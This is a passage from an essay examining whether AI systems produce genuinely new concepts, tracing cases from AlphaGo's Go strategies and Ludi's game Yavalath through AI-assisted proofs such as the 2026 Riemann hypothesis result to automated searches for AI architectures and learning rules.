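In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreated it to that square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six, and continue developing with an advantage. Without the pawn's advance, White would have been losing. Chess players know each of these elements, but in another puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster described an idea as "not natural".

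The experiment is small, and random differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles could explain some of the gain. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may also have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied equally strange positions unrelated to the concepts would have helped to separate this effect from learning the concepts themselves. Schut and colleagues also found it hard to say what the puzzles for a concept have in common. A concept that nobody can state is hard to criticise or apply outside chess, though people can learn it from examples, which is how Kuhn thought scientists learn a paradigm.

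### Whether this is conceptual originality

The early 3-3 invasion has several features of a new paradigm on a small scale. Experts had considered the move and rejected it because of how much they thought a wall was worth compared with a corner. The program's games led them to revise that view, and professionals then built new openings on the move. AlphaZero's chess ideas could not have come from human games, because it trained without any.

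However, these systems only had to explore in Boden's sense, working within the rules of an accepted style, because the legal moves and the definition of winning never changed. AlphaZero could play millions of games quickly, and every game ended with a clear result. DeepMind's researchers also supplied the search method and the network's architecture.

The fixed rules of Go do not prevent conceptual change, because players can revise their theory of good play while the rules stay the same. AlphaGo changed that theory, much as Einstein changed physicists' theory of the laws of nature and not the laws themselves. The more important difference from physics is that AlphaZero was given the rules at the start, whereas physicists have to infer the laws of nature from expensive experiments. DeepMind's later program MuZero narrowed this gap by learning to predict what it needed for planning without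 being given the rules, but it still received a clear result from each of a vast number of games, and few sciences offer anything similar. AlphaGo also did not have to explain its theory of good play, which people worked out from its games.

### Inventing a game as good as Go

The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* quotes Hassabis setting a harder test: systems can play Go at a world champion's level, "But could a system invent Go?" He thought at the time that systems were still far from that kind of creativity. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports a similar demand for science, that AI should produce groundbreaking conjectures as well as solve existing ones.

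In the late 2000s Cameron Browne, a computer scientist in Australia, developed Ludi, a program that invented a publishable game. Ludi describes games in a formal language and creates new ones by mixing and altering the rules of existing games. It plays each new game against itself and scores it on qualities such as balance, drama and uncertainty about the winner. Of the nearly 1,400 games it produced, only 19 were playable.

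The best known is Yavalath, which a small company published in 2009. Players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagons. A player who gets four in a row wins, but a player who gets three in a row without making four loses. Suppose White has two adjacent pieces, a gap and then a third piece in the same line. White threatens to fill the gap and win, so Black must fill it first. If that gives Black three in a row, Black loses. White can win by forcing Black into a losing move, a tactic that isn't stated in either rule but follows from the two together.

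Yavalath is a good example of combinational creativity, because winning or losing by making a row of pieces was not new. Browne supplied the library of existing games, the language for describing rules, and the measures of quality, which he weighted using people's ratings of existing games. GAVEL, a 2024 system by Graham Todd and colleagues, replaced random changes with a language model that rewrites parts of a game's description. It still learned from existing games and relied on measures that its designers chose. In 2020 a DeepMind team that included Hassabis used AlphaZero to assess how nine variants of chess, such as one without castling, would play. People had proposed the rules for these variants.

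Writing down the rules of Go is probably the easier part of Hassabis's test. They are so short that a program with a suitable language for describing games could find them by systematic search, along with an enormous number of bad games. Recognising Go as a good game is harder, because it looks pointless when both players move at random. Self-play could help by measuring depth. Researchers could train a program on a new game for longer and longer and check whether each stronger version still beats the last. At three days per game, AlphaGo Zero's training time, testing all of Ludi's games one after another would take more than eleven years on the same hardware, though a program could discard most of them quickly. A deep game can also be tedious, so people would still have to play the remaining games and decide whether they wanted to continue.

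## What AI has contributed to mathematics and theoretical physics

A Go program learns from the result of each game whether its moves were good. A program that writes proofs in Lean gets equally clear feedback, because a checker accepts or rejects every step. But mathematicians also form concepts, such as the prime number, and make conjectures, which are statements they believe but cannot yet prove, such as Goldbach's claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean can check only proofs, such as Euclid's argument that there are infinitely many primes, so a system that is good at proving isn't necessarily good at forming concepts or making conjectures.

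### Earlier programs for conjectures and concepts

Douglas Lenat's program AM, written at Stanford in the 1970s, was an ambitious early attempt to form mathematical concepts by computer. It began with about a hundred concepts from set theory and some 250 rules of thumb for altering concepts and rating how interesting the results were. After AM formed the concept of a divisor, a rule to look at extreme cases led it to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, though it could not prove anything.

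Critics disputed how much of this was AM's own work. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna found that Lenat's general account of AM did not match what the program did, and that some of its important steps depended on special-purpose code. Lenat also watched AM run and could name concepts he recognised, which made the program more likely to explore them.

Lenat and John Seely Brown offered another explanation the same year. AM stored each concept as a short program in LISP, a language well suited to mathematics. Lenat had supplied a test for whether two lists are identical, which compares their first items and then repeats the test on the rest. Without the comparison of first items, the test checks only whether the lists are equally long, which is the basis of the concept of number. AM could therefore reach that concept in LISP with a single deletion. It had little success once its concepts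 needed longer programs, because random changes to those programs were nearly always useless.

Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz developed at the University of Houston in the 1980s, made conjectures about graphs. It proposed inequalities between known properties and kept only those that held for every graph in its collection and gave a tighter bound than earlier inequalities for at least one graph. One conjecture was that the average distance between two points of a connected graph never exceeds its independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. For four points joined in a line, the average distance is about 1.7 and the independence number is 2. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988. Graffiti showed that a program can filter conjectures with little computation, but people chose the properties it compared.

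In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with mathematicians who study knots, which are closed loops in space. They trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature, a whole number calculated from its diagram, using measurements of the geometry of the space around the knot. The network did much better than chance, which suggested an unknown relation. The researchers then found that only three of the measurements had much effect on the prediction. The mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby combined these three into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that it stays close to twice the signature, within a margin set by the volume of the space. They found counterexamples, added a correction and proved the corrected version. The network helped identify the relevant measurements, but people formed the concept, the conjecture and the proof.

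DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, used a language model to write programs that construct mathematical objects, including cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For *n* = 2, the four lists (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form one. The model repeatedly rewrote a short function that set the order in which a fixed program tried to add lists to the collection. A second program ran each version, measured the resulting cap set and returned the best versions to the model to revise. For *n* = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, while the largest previously known had 496. People could read the function that produced it, and symmetries they noticed in such functions helped them narrow later searches. Here too, people supplied the question and the measure of success.

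### From a geometry problem to 722 manuscripts

AI systems still had modest mathematical abilities as recently as October 2024. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* describes a Meta model that looked for Lyapunov functions, quantities used to show that a moving system such as a pendulum will stay stable. It found them for 10.1% of randomly generated problems, compared with 2.1% for earlier algorithms. In 2026, AI systems began to settle questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

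On 20 May OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In *A historic day for mathematics*, the mathematician Dan Romik (2026) called the date an important milestone in the history of mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs of points, out of *n* points on a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with unit spacing, almost every point has four neighbours one unit away, which gives about 2*n* pairs. Shrinking the grid until the distance √65 becomes one unit gives more pairs. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², almost every point then has 16 neighbours one unit away, which gives about 8*n* pairs. Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give a larger multiple of *n*, but the multiple grows very slowly as *n* increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that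 for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs stays below *n* to that power once *n* is large enough.

OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements whose number of pairs grows like a fixed power of *n* greater than 1. Most specialists had believed Erdős, so the result is a useful dissent from the consensus, and one that others could check. The construction replaces the square grid with number systems that algebraic number theorists had studied for decades, which makes it a combination in Boden's sense.

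In September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. A simpler equation shows how this might happen. If a quantity *y* grows at the rate *y*² and starts at 1, then *y* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. Adding a friction term, −2*y*, can prevent this. At the rate *y*² − 2*y*, a quantity that starts at 1 decays to zero, but one that starts at 3 still becomes infinite. In a fluid, the flow carries its own motion along, which can reinforce it much as the *y*² term does, while viscosity acts like friction. It is hard to determine which effect is stronger in three dimensions.

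OpenAI's proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite when an outside force pushes it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers the same day on similar breakdowns in certain fluid equations under a smooth force. On 20 November they released a 79-page paper in which they claim a stronger result, that the fluid reaches infinite speed with no outside force. The proof depends on a numerical certificate, which they had not yet released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* described the paper.

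In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, in what mathematicians now call "The Drop", and soon withdrew three. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in the release. Tao had told Live Science to expect something similar within a few years, with AI systems working through thousands of conjectures from the literature and solving a few prominent ones. The three withdrawals imply an error rate of at least 0.4%, and the true rate may be higher because mathematicians cannot have read most of the manuscripts closely yet.

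OpenAI's October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. All of these results answer questions that people had already posed.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says about primes

Up to 100, 25% of the whole numbers are prime, but up to a million only about 7.8% are. To measure how regularly the primes thin out, number theorists use the von Mangoldt sum. They go through the numbers up to *X* and add log *p* whenever they reach a power of a prime *p*. For *X* = 10, the powers are 2, 4, 8, 3, 9, 5 and 7, and the sum is

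3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7 ≈ 7.83.

For large *X*, the sum is close to *X* itself. The remaining error depends on the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers *s*. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where the function equals zero have real parts between 0 and 1. A zero with real part *σ* contributes an error to the sum that grows like *X* to the power *σ*. The zeros come in pairs, with real parts *σ* and 1 − *σ*, so the errors are as small as possible if every real part is exactly 1/2. This is the Riemann hypothesis.

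The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is only that every real part stays below some fixed number less than 1. If that number were 0.9, the error for *X* = 10¹² could be of the order of 63 billion, while the full hypothesis reduces it to the order of a million, apart from a slowly growing factor. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised hypothesis, a similar claim about primes in regular sequences, such as those ending in 7. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that this is "vastly more important".

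### Stepanov's method

The function-field analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, which Weil proved in the 1940s, is easier than the hypothesis itself. It replaces whole numbers with polynomials whose coefficients come from a finite number system, such as the remainders 0 to 6 left after division by 7. In this setting, the hypothesis limits how many solutions an equation can have.

One example is the equation *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1, where *x* and *y* are remainders after division by a prime *p*. The hypothesis implies that, for nearly every prime, the number of solutions differs from *p* by at most 2√*p*. For *p* = 7, that limit is about 5.3. The equation has four solutions, (0, 1), (0, 6), (2, 2) and (2, 5), so the difference is 3.

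Weil's proof covers all equations in two variables and uses advanced algebraic geometry. In 1969 the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov found a different proof for equations such as the one above, which uses only elementary properties of polynomials. Lichtman (2020) notes that later mathematicians reduced this type of proof to five pages. The argument runs as follows:

1. Call *x* good if *x*³ + *x* + 1 is a nonzero square. Each good *x* gives two solutions, one for each square root, and about half of all values should be good.
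2. Construct a polynomial, not identically zero, that vanishes *M* times at every good *x*. This means that the polynomial and its first *M* − 1 derivatives are all zero there. The number *M* is the multiplicity.
3. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counted with multiplicity. The number of good values is therefore at most *D*/*M*.
4. A similar argument limits the number of values for which *x*³ + *x* + 1 is not a square. Together, the two limits show that the number of solutions is close to *p*.

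Suppose *p* is about 10,000, so there should be about 5,000 good values. The obvious polynomial that vanishes once at each is (*x*³ + *x* + 1)^((*p*−1)/2) − 1. Its degree is about 15,000, so it only shows that there are at most 15,000 good values, which is useless. But a polynomial of degree 510,000 that vanished 100 times at each good value would show that there are at most 5,100. Using a polynomial that vanishes *M* times at each good value makes the estimate sharp, and the best choice of *M* is roughly √*p*.

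### The substitute for multiplicity

For whole numbers, divisibility plays the part of vanishing. A number that is divisible three times by each of 2, 3 and 5 must be zero or at least 2³ × 3³ × 5³ = 27,000 in size. More generally, if a nonzero whole number *N* is divisible *M* times by each prime in some set, then

*M* × (the sum of log *p* over those primes) ≤ log |*N*|.

The sum in brackets is nearly the von Mangoldt sum, and log |*N*| corresponds to the degree. Constructing a number that is highly divisible but not too large would therefore give an upper bound on the primes. But Stepanov controlled multiplicity with derivatives, and nobody can differentiate a whole number in the ordinary sense.

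Alpöge's four-page note of 20 November, which the blogger Zvi quotes at length, describes a chain of *theta lifts* that imitates multiplicity. A theta function is a series such as

*θ*(*q*) = 1 + 2*q* + 2*q*⁴ + 2*q*⁹ + …,

whose exponents are the square numbers. Theta functions have an unusual number of symmetries, and functions with symmetries of this kind are called automorphic forms. A theta lift multiplies one automorphic form by a theta function in two sets of variables and integrates over the first set. The result is an automorphic form in the second set, and a mathematician can lift that again. In Alpöge's description, each lift does the work of one unit of multiplicity.

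Alpöge wrote that Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts for a von Mangoldt sum up to *X*. For *X* = 10,000, that is 100 lifts, the same as the multiplicity in the example for Stepanov's method. He wrote that the choice would astonish other mathematicians, but added, "what else could it be?" He may have had the match with √*p* in mind. If so, Claude's suggestion was an analogy, although applying it to theta lifts was far from routine.

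Alpöge says he chose the approach. He wanted to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler problem, and he found a setting where they might work again. Claude then supplied a long series of steps, including the length of the chain. The work took about six weeks by his timeline, which runs from OpenAI's announcement of what he calls the Stepanov determinant on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. The idea of returning to Stepanov may therefore have come partly from OpenAI's AI-generated work. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces.

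This account of the proof is provisional. In a footnote, Alpöge wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

### Certification and shorter versions

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. On 21 November, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main library of proofs, said they had full confidence in the result. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed that all the files compile, that the theorem proved is the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof adds no unproven assumptions. Checking the theorem's statement matters because Lean would also accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

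Lean's kernel, a small program that applies basic logical rules, makes the final check. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) describes a claim of a fatal flaw that spread widely online, but reports that, according to the experts, everything has held up.

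Alpöge first said the written-out proof was too long for anyone to read, then said on 23 November that his page count was a joke. The length of the code was real, but he admitted much of it was "garbage". Two days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two much shorter versions. The table combines details from Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) and the Czech site Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

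| Version | Length | Status in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code | 17.4 million lines | Certified on 21 November |
| Sernau's readable Lean version | about 300,000 lines | Passed independent computer checks |
| Sernau's compact Lean version | about 76,000 lines | Passed independent computer checks |
| Michael Rubinstein's account in ordinary mathematics | 265 pages | Incomplete |
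| Bartosz Naskręcki's account | 1,155 pages | Written with much help from AI; no full human review |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project's account | 1,687 pages | Written with much help from AI; no full human review |

Someone reading 1,000 lines a day would need almost 48 years to read the original code and 76 days to read the compact version. Code this compact is still hard to understand, which is why the readable version is about four times as long.

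Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, explains the central argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, he connects the distribution of primes with theta functions and with elliptic curves that have complex multiplication. An elliptic curve is given by an equation like the one in Stepanov's example, and complex multiplication means it has extra symmetries. For example, *y*² = *x*³ − *x* still holds if you replace *x* with −*x* and *y* with *iy*, where *i*² = −1. One central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size, which leads to the exponent 1/2. Rubinstein's account therefore supports Alpöge's claim that the argument is based on Stepanov's.

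### Whether the proof contains a new concept

In March, Tao said that a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. His statement is valuable here because he made it eight months before the proof. In October, five weeks before Alpöge announced the proof, Tao said on a podcast that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make progress around 2050.

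Tao's mistake about timing does not show that he was wrong about the content. AI could have succeeded early because the problem needed no new idea, or because AI had one. Nobody has yet pointed to a new type of mathematics in the proof. The case for a new connection is better, but the subjects in Rubinstein's account were already connected. Riemann used a theta function in 1859 to prove that the zeta function is symmetric, and number theorists have studied complex multiplication since the nineteenth century. The use of these tools in place of multiplicity may be new. That would be a smaller novelty than Tao seems to have had in mind, though it may have been what was needed to solve the problem.

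Keating said that the quasi-Riemann proof used many things that people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. At first glance, he thought that Alpöge and Claude's proof used "completely different ingredients". Those ingredients may still be old, however, and he was speaking before anyone had published a shorter version. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much was deep theory building and how much was existing technique. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know what it was. Rubinstein's account has only begun to resolve these uncertainties, so there is still reason to suspend judgement.

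The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes a harsher remark from Tao: "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." The article presents this as his response to the Riemann proof. But The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that he said the proof will take time to digest, so he may have meant earlier results or what mathematicians had learned so far.

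In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador tried to measure how widely the proof ranges across fields. With Claude's help, he sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields and assigned each file of a Lean proof to one of them, using the file's name and the names of the results in it. He then calculated how many fields a proof's steps are effectively spread over and the share of links between steps that cross fields. The Riemann proof scored higher on both measures, with 12 fields and 29% of links, than OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and three proofs that people had found, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem.

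Zador, who notes that he is not a mathematician, concludes that the map largely supports mathematicians' claim that AI proofs draw on more areas than human ones. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search in chess. However, the sample is only five proofs, and he assigned fields more roughly for two of them. The numbers also depend on which code the map includes. A proof with a lot of unnecessary material may use fields that the argument does not need, so the calculation would be worth repeating for the compact version.

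The map also cannot detect a new concept, because it assigns every step to one of 35 fields taken from existing papers. If Claude had invented a new subject, the map would have divided it among those fields, and the result would have looked like a broad recombination. Breadth is consistent with a proof that joins many known techniques, but a proof with a new central concept could be equally broad.

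Searching through the definitions would be more informative, and the shorter versions make this practical. Mathematicians could replace each new definition with what it stands for, wherever it occurs, and see how much longer the proof becomes. A definition that saves ten lines is an abbreviation, but one that saves 50,000 lines, or makes several apparently unrelated arguments identical, is a good candidate for a new concept.

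### Theory building

Weil and Stepanov proved the same kind of theorem, but Weil also built theory, and his work had far greater effects. To justify his proof, he rebuilt part of the foundations of algebraic geometry. He then stated more general conjectures, and Alexander Grothendieck and others spent the 1950s and 1960s creating the theory that led to their proof. Stepanov's work consisted mainly of a proof, which was shorter and easier than Weil's but led to no comparable change.

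This history shows that a theorem whose first proof led to a new theory may not need one. Stepanov had the advantage of knowing from Weil's proof that the result was true. Alpöge and Claude had no earlier proof to rely on, but almost everyone already believed the hypothesis. Their argument derives from the elementary proof, not from Weil's, so it may settle the question without creating much theory.

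The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people "understand and think more clearly". By that standard, most of the work remains. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the proof does not answer the question "why?" at all. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, was more hopeful. He wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin," and compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right volume in a library containing every possible book.

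Alpöge thinks most of his argument will turn out to be unnecessary. He wrote that the Riemann hypothesis "should be easy", and that if it is hard, mathematicians have set up the subject badly. If he is right, there is a better framework that neither he nor Claude has found. A person or system that found it would be building theory, even though the theorem is already proved.

On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to some Dedekind zeta functions. These generalize Riemann's zeta function from the whole numbers to larger number systems, such as the numbers *a* + *b*√2, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The new Lean proof assumes three published theorems, and mathematicians still have to check that the code states them correctly. If the extension holds, the method works on more than one problem, which is necessary but not sufficient for a new theory.

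A human proof may soon be available for comparison. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians released a draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Masullo says it is not fit for submission. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford University, called it credible and said it takes a completely different approach. If Masullo can complete it, mathematicians will be able to compare the definitions each proof needed and see which ones others go on to use.

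Easier proofs may also affect the supply of questions. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that good conjectures are limited, and that mathematicians used to find new ones while struggling with old ones. Lakatos's example of Euler's formula for solids fits this argument. A system that solves 700 problems without anyone following the arguments could use up conjectures faster than people replace them. But AI systems can also generate conjectures, as Graffiti did, and a model that can settle thousands quickly could discard the easy ones. It is unclear whether it could recognise the few that would reorganise a field.

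People still seem to choose most of the problems. An earlier paper on the zeros of the zeta function names Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification, but also states that a person, Jarred Sumner, posed the problem and guided the investigation.

### Theoretical physics

A physical theory must be consistent and agree with nature, so a proof checker can't certify it. But some parts of theoretical physics are close to mathematics. In February 2026 a group of physicists and OpenAI published a formula for a kind of interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had generally assumed that these interactions have zero probability, but the human researchers found an exception when the particles' motions line up in a special way, which gave them a reason to look for a formula. They calculated the answer by hand for up to six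 gluons, but the expressions quickly became unwieldy. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons, which another OpenAI model then proved.

Quantum gravity is a much harder test because it probably requires a new framework. In general relativity, space and time are smooth, whereas quantum theory describes matter and the other forces using probabilities and discrete exchanges. The usual method of turning a classical theory into a quantum one fails for gravity because it produces infinities at very high energies, and physicists could remove them only by measuring an unlimited number of new constants. According to Defector, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens on the problem and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

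One failure does not show that AI cannot solve the problem, since physicists have also failed to solve it for about a century. It does show how much harder the work is for a system that has no clear way to check its answers. The effects of quantum gravity should become strong at energies around 10¹⁹ billion electronvolts, roughly 10¹⁵ times what the largest particle collider reaches, so experiments are unlikely to distinguish between proposals soon. A program could automatically test whether a proposed theory meets some requirements, such as reproducing general relativity over long distances and giving Stephen Hawking's formula for the entropy of a black hole, which is proportional to its surface area. String theory meets both requirements in the cases that physicists can calculate, but after about fifty years they still do not know whether it describes the world.

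## Whether progress in AI needs new paradigms

AI researchers can often test an idea within days by training a model and measuring its performance, whereas physicists cannot yet test theories of quantum gravity. A system that makes only small improvements might therefore make a lot of progress in AI research. If small improvements are enough, such systems could automate progress in AI without originating a paradigm. Otherwise, progress will slow as the easy improvements run out, until a person or a machine has the next large idea.

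### How much came from a few large changes

Researchers measure progress in AI methods as *algorithmic efficiency*. A method that reaches the same performance with half the computation has an efficiency gain of 2. Gains from independent changes multiply, so three changes with gains of 10, 5 and 2 give a total gain of 100. To divide the credit, researchers take logarithms. If the total gain is *G*, a change with gain *g* has the share

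ln *g* / ln *G*.

The shares here are 50%, 35% and 15%, which add up to 100% because logarithms turn a product into a sum. Assigning credit by the amount of computation saved would make each share depend on the order of the changes. With training that originally took 1,000 units of computation, the tenfold gain would save 900 units if it came first but only 90 if it came last.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023. They estimated that the transformer contributed a gain of about 7-fold, with a plausible range of 3 to 46. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 20% of the total gain (ln 7/ln 22,000).

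Their main model assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them, at a range of small sizes. Most refinements of the transformer since 2017 reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2, and these savings hardly changed with scale. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale.

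Suppose an old design's error falls in proportion to *C*⁻ᵃ as the computation *C* grows, and a new design's error falls in proportion to *C*⁻ᵇ, where *b* is larger than *a*. The efficiency gain is then proportional to *C* to the power 1 − *a*/*b*. If *a* is 0.08 and *b* is 0.10, that power is 0.2, so a gain of 2 in a small test would become a gain of 20 in a run 100,000 times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the trends they measured to the training runs of 2023, which used about 10²² arithmetic operations. They could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

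| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The second row concerns how developers divide a fixed training budget between a larger model and more text. An influential rule from 2020 led developers to put too much of the budget into model size, and DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022 with a rule known as Chinchilla scaling.

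By this estimate, one architecture accounts for most of the progress. But the LSTMs in the experiment used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the figure of 352 depends on a trend continuing until compute is about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises this as a heroic extrapolation. The total also falls short of Ho's 22,000, and improvements that nobody has measured may account for the difference. The transformer's share could plausibly be anywhere between the two estimates.

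In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) studied the years after the transformer by training small models with one published design and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text brought a 12.0-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain, so text accounts for about two thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale. The two gains multiply to 44, but the newest design trained on the newest text achieved only about a 15-fold gain, so they overlapped. Patel and Han add that the new designs were probably most valuable for making much larger training runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot measure.

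All the designs in that experiment are transformers, so AI advanced for six years without replacing its basic architecture. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of this advance came from applying more and more computation to an idea from 2017. They also show that the usual measure of progress can mislead. Transformers that use only part of the network for each token are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, whatever their size. A series of ever larger models of this kind therefore makes no progress in efficiency when compared with ordinary transformers, but improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs.

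### What AI systems have found in AI research

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, extends FunSearch's method, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best versions go into the next round. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve can change code in any programming language and keeps some variety among its candidates so that one approach does not dominate too early. People still supply the instructions, a starting program and the evaluator that scores candidates. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions.

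Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and a faster way to multiply matrices that cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. Google put both into use, but they are small changes to components. Matching the transformer's 352-fold gain would take almost 600 savings of 1%, and tripling efficiency every year would take about 110 annually. An automated system might find that many if enough existed, but a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

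A more fundamental target is the rule by which a system learns. In reinforcement learning, a rule designed by researchers uses an agent's actions and rewards to update its weights. Most of these rules rely on a *value function*, a prediction of the agent's total future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described it as an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to such basic concepts.

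Five years later, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used a second network to set the targets that agents learn from. Many agents played 57 Atari video games, and the system adjusted the second network so that the agents it taught earned more reward. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives the resulting rule's average score as 13.86, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The rule did better than the rules people had designed and also worked on games that weren't used to discover it.

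The agents made some predictions to which nobody had assigned a meaning. Some of these came to reflect upcoming large rewards, and others how varied the agent's future choices would be. This comes closer to a new concept than anything AlphaEvolve found in Google's systems. But the researchers also supplied a conventional value function, and the learning rule kept the existing framework, in which agents learn from rewards by gradually changing their weights. No frontier developer appears to have said that it uses the rule to train its main models.

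ASI-Arch searches for new network designs. Its agents propose a change to a network, write the code, train the modified network, analyse the result and start again. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) reports 1,773 experiments and 105 new designs for linear attention, which omits softmax and is related to Schmidhuber's fast weights. The paper first appeared as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. That earlier title is easy to criticise because ASI-Arch produced variants of one known kind of network and tested them at small sizes. A search that keeps the best of 1,773 attempts will also keep some that scored well by chance.

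Two successors appeared in 2026. One, *ASI-Evolve*, describes a system that searches for better training data and training algorithms as well as architectures. The system began its architecture search with about 150 notes from 100 papers. Its best design scored about one point higher than DeltaNet, a standard linear-attention network. That is nearly three times the gain of Mamba2, a leading human design, which scores 0.34 points higher than DeltaNet.

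*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) presents Context-First DeltaNet, which a team of agents found after evaluating 63 candidates. Alongside the table of associations *S* that every linear-attention network keeps, the new design has a vector *c*, so its prediction for key *k* becomes

*Sk* + *c*.

When the prediction is wrong, the network first corrects *c*, which applies to every key, and then uses *S* to correct the remaining error. Statisticians similarly subtract an average before fitting individual differences. The design reportedly remained effective in a model with about 1.3 billion weights. This is a better test than ASI-Arch's, but frontier models are far larger.

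The change is sensible and easy to understand, but it modifies one component of an existing design. No frontier developer has announced using an architecture from any of these searches, although developers often keep their designs secret. The searches were very unlikely to find a different kind of paradigm because people had chosen linear attention as the subject and benchmark scores as the goal.

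### Missing ideas or more scale

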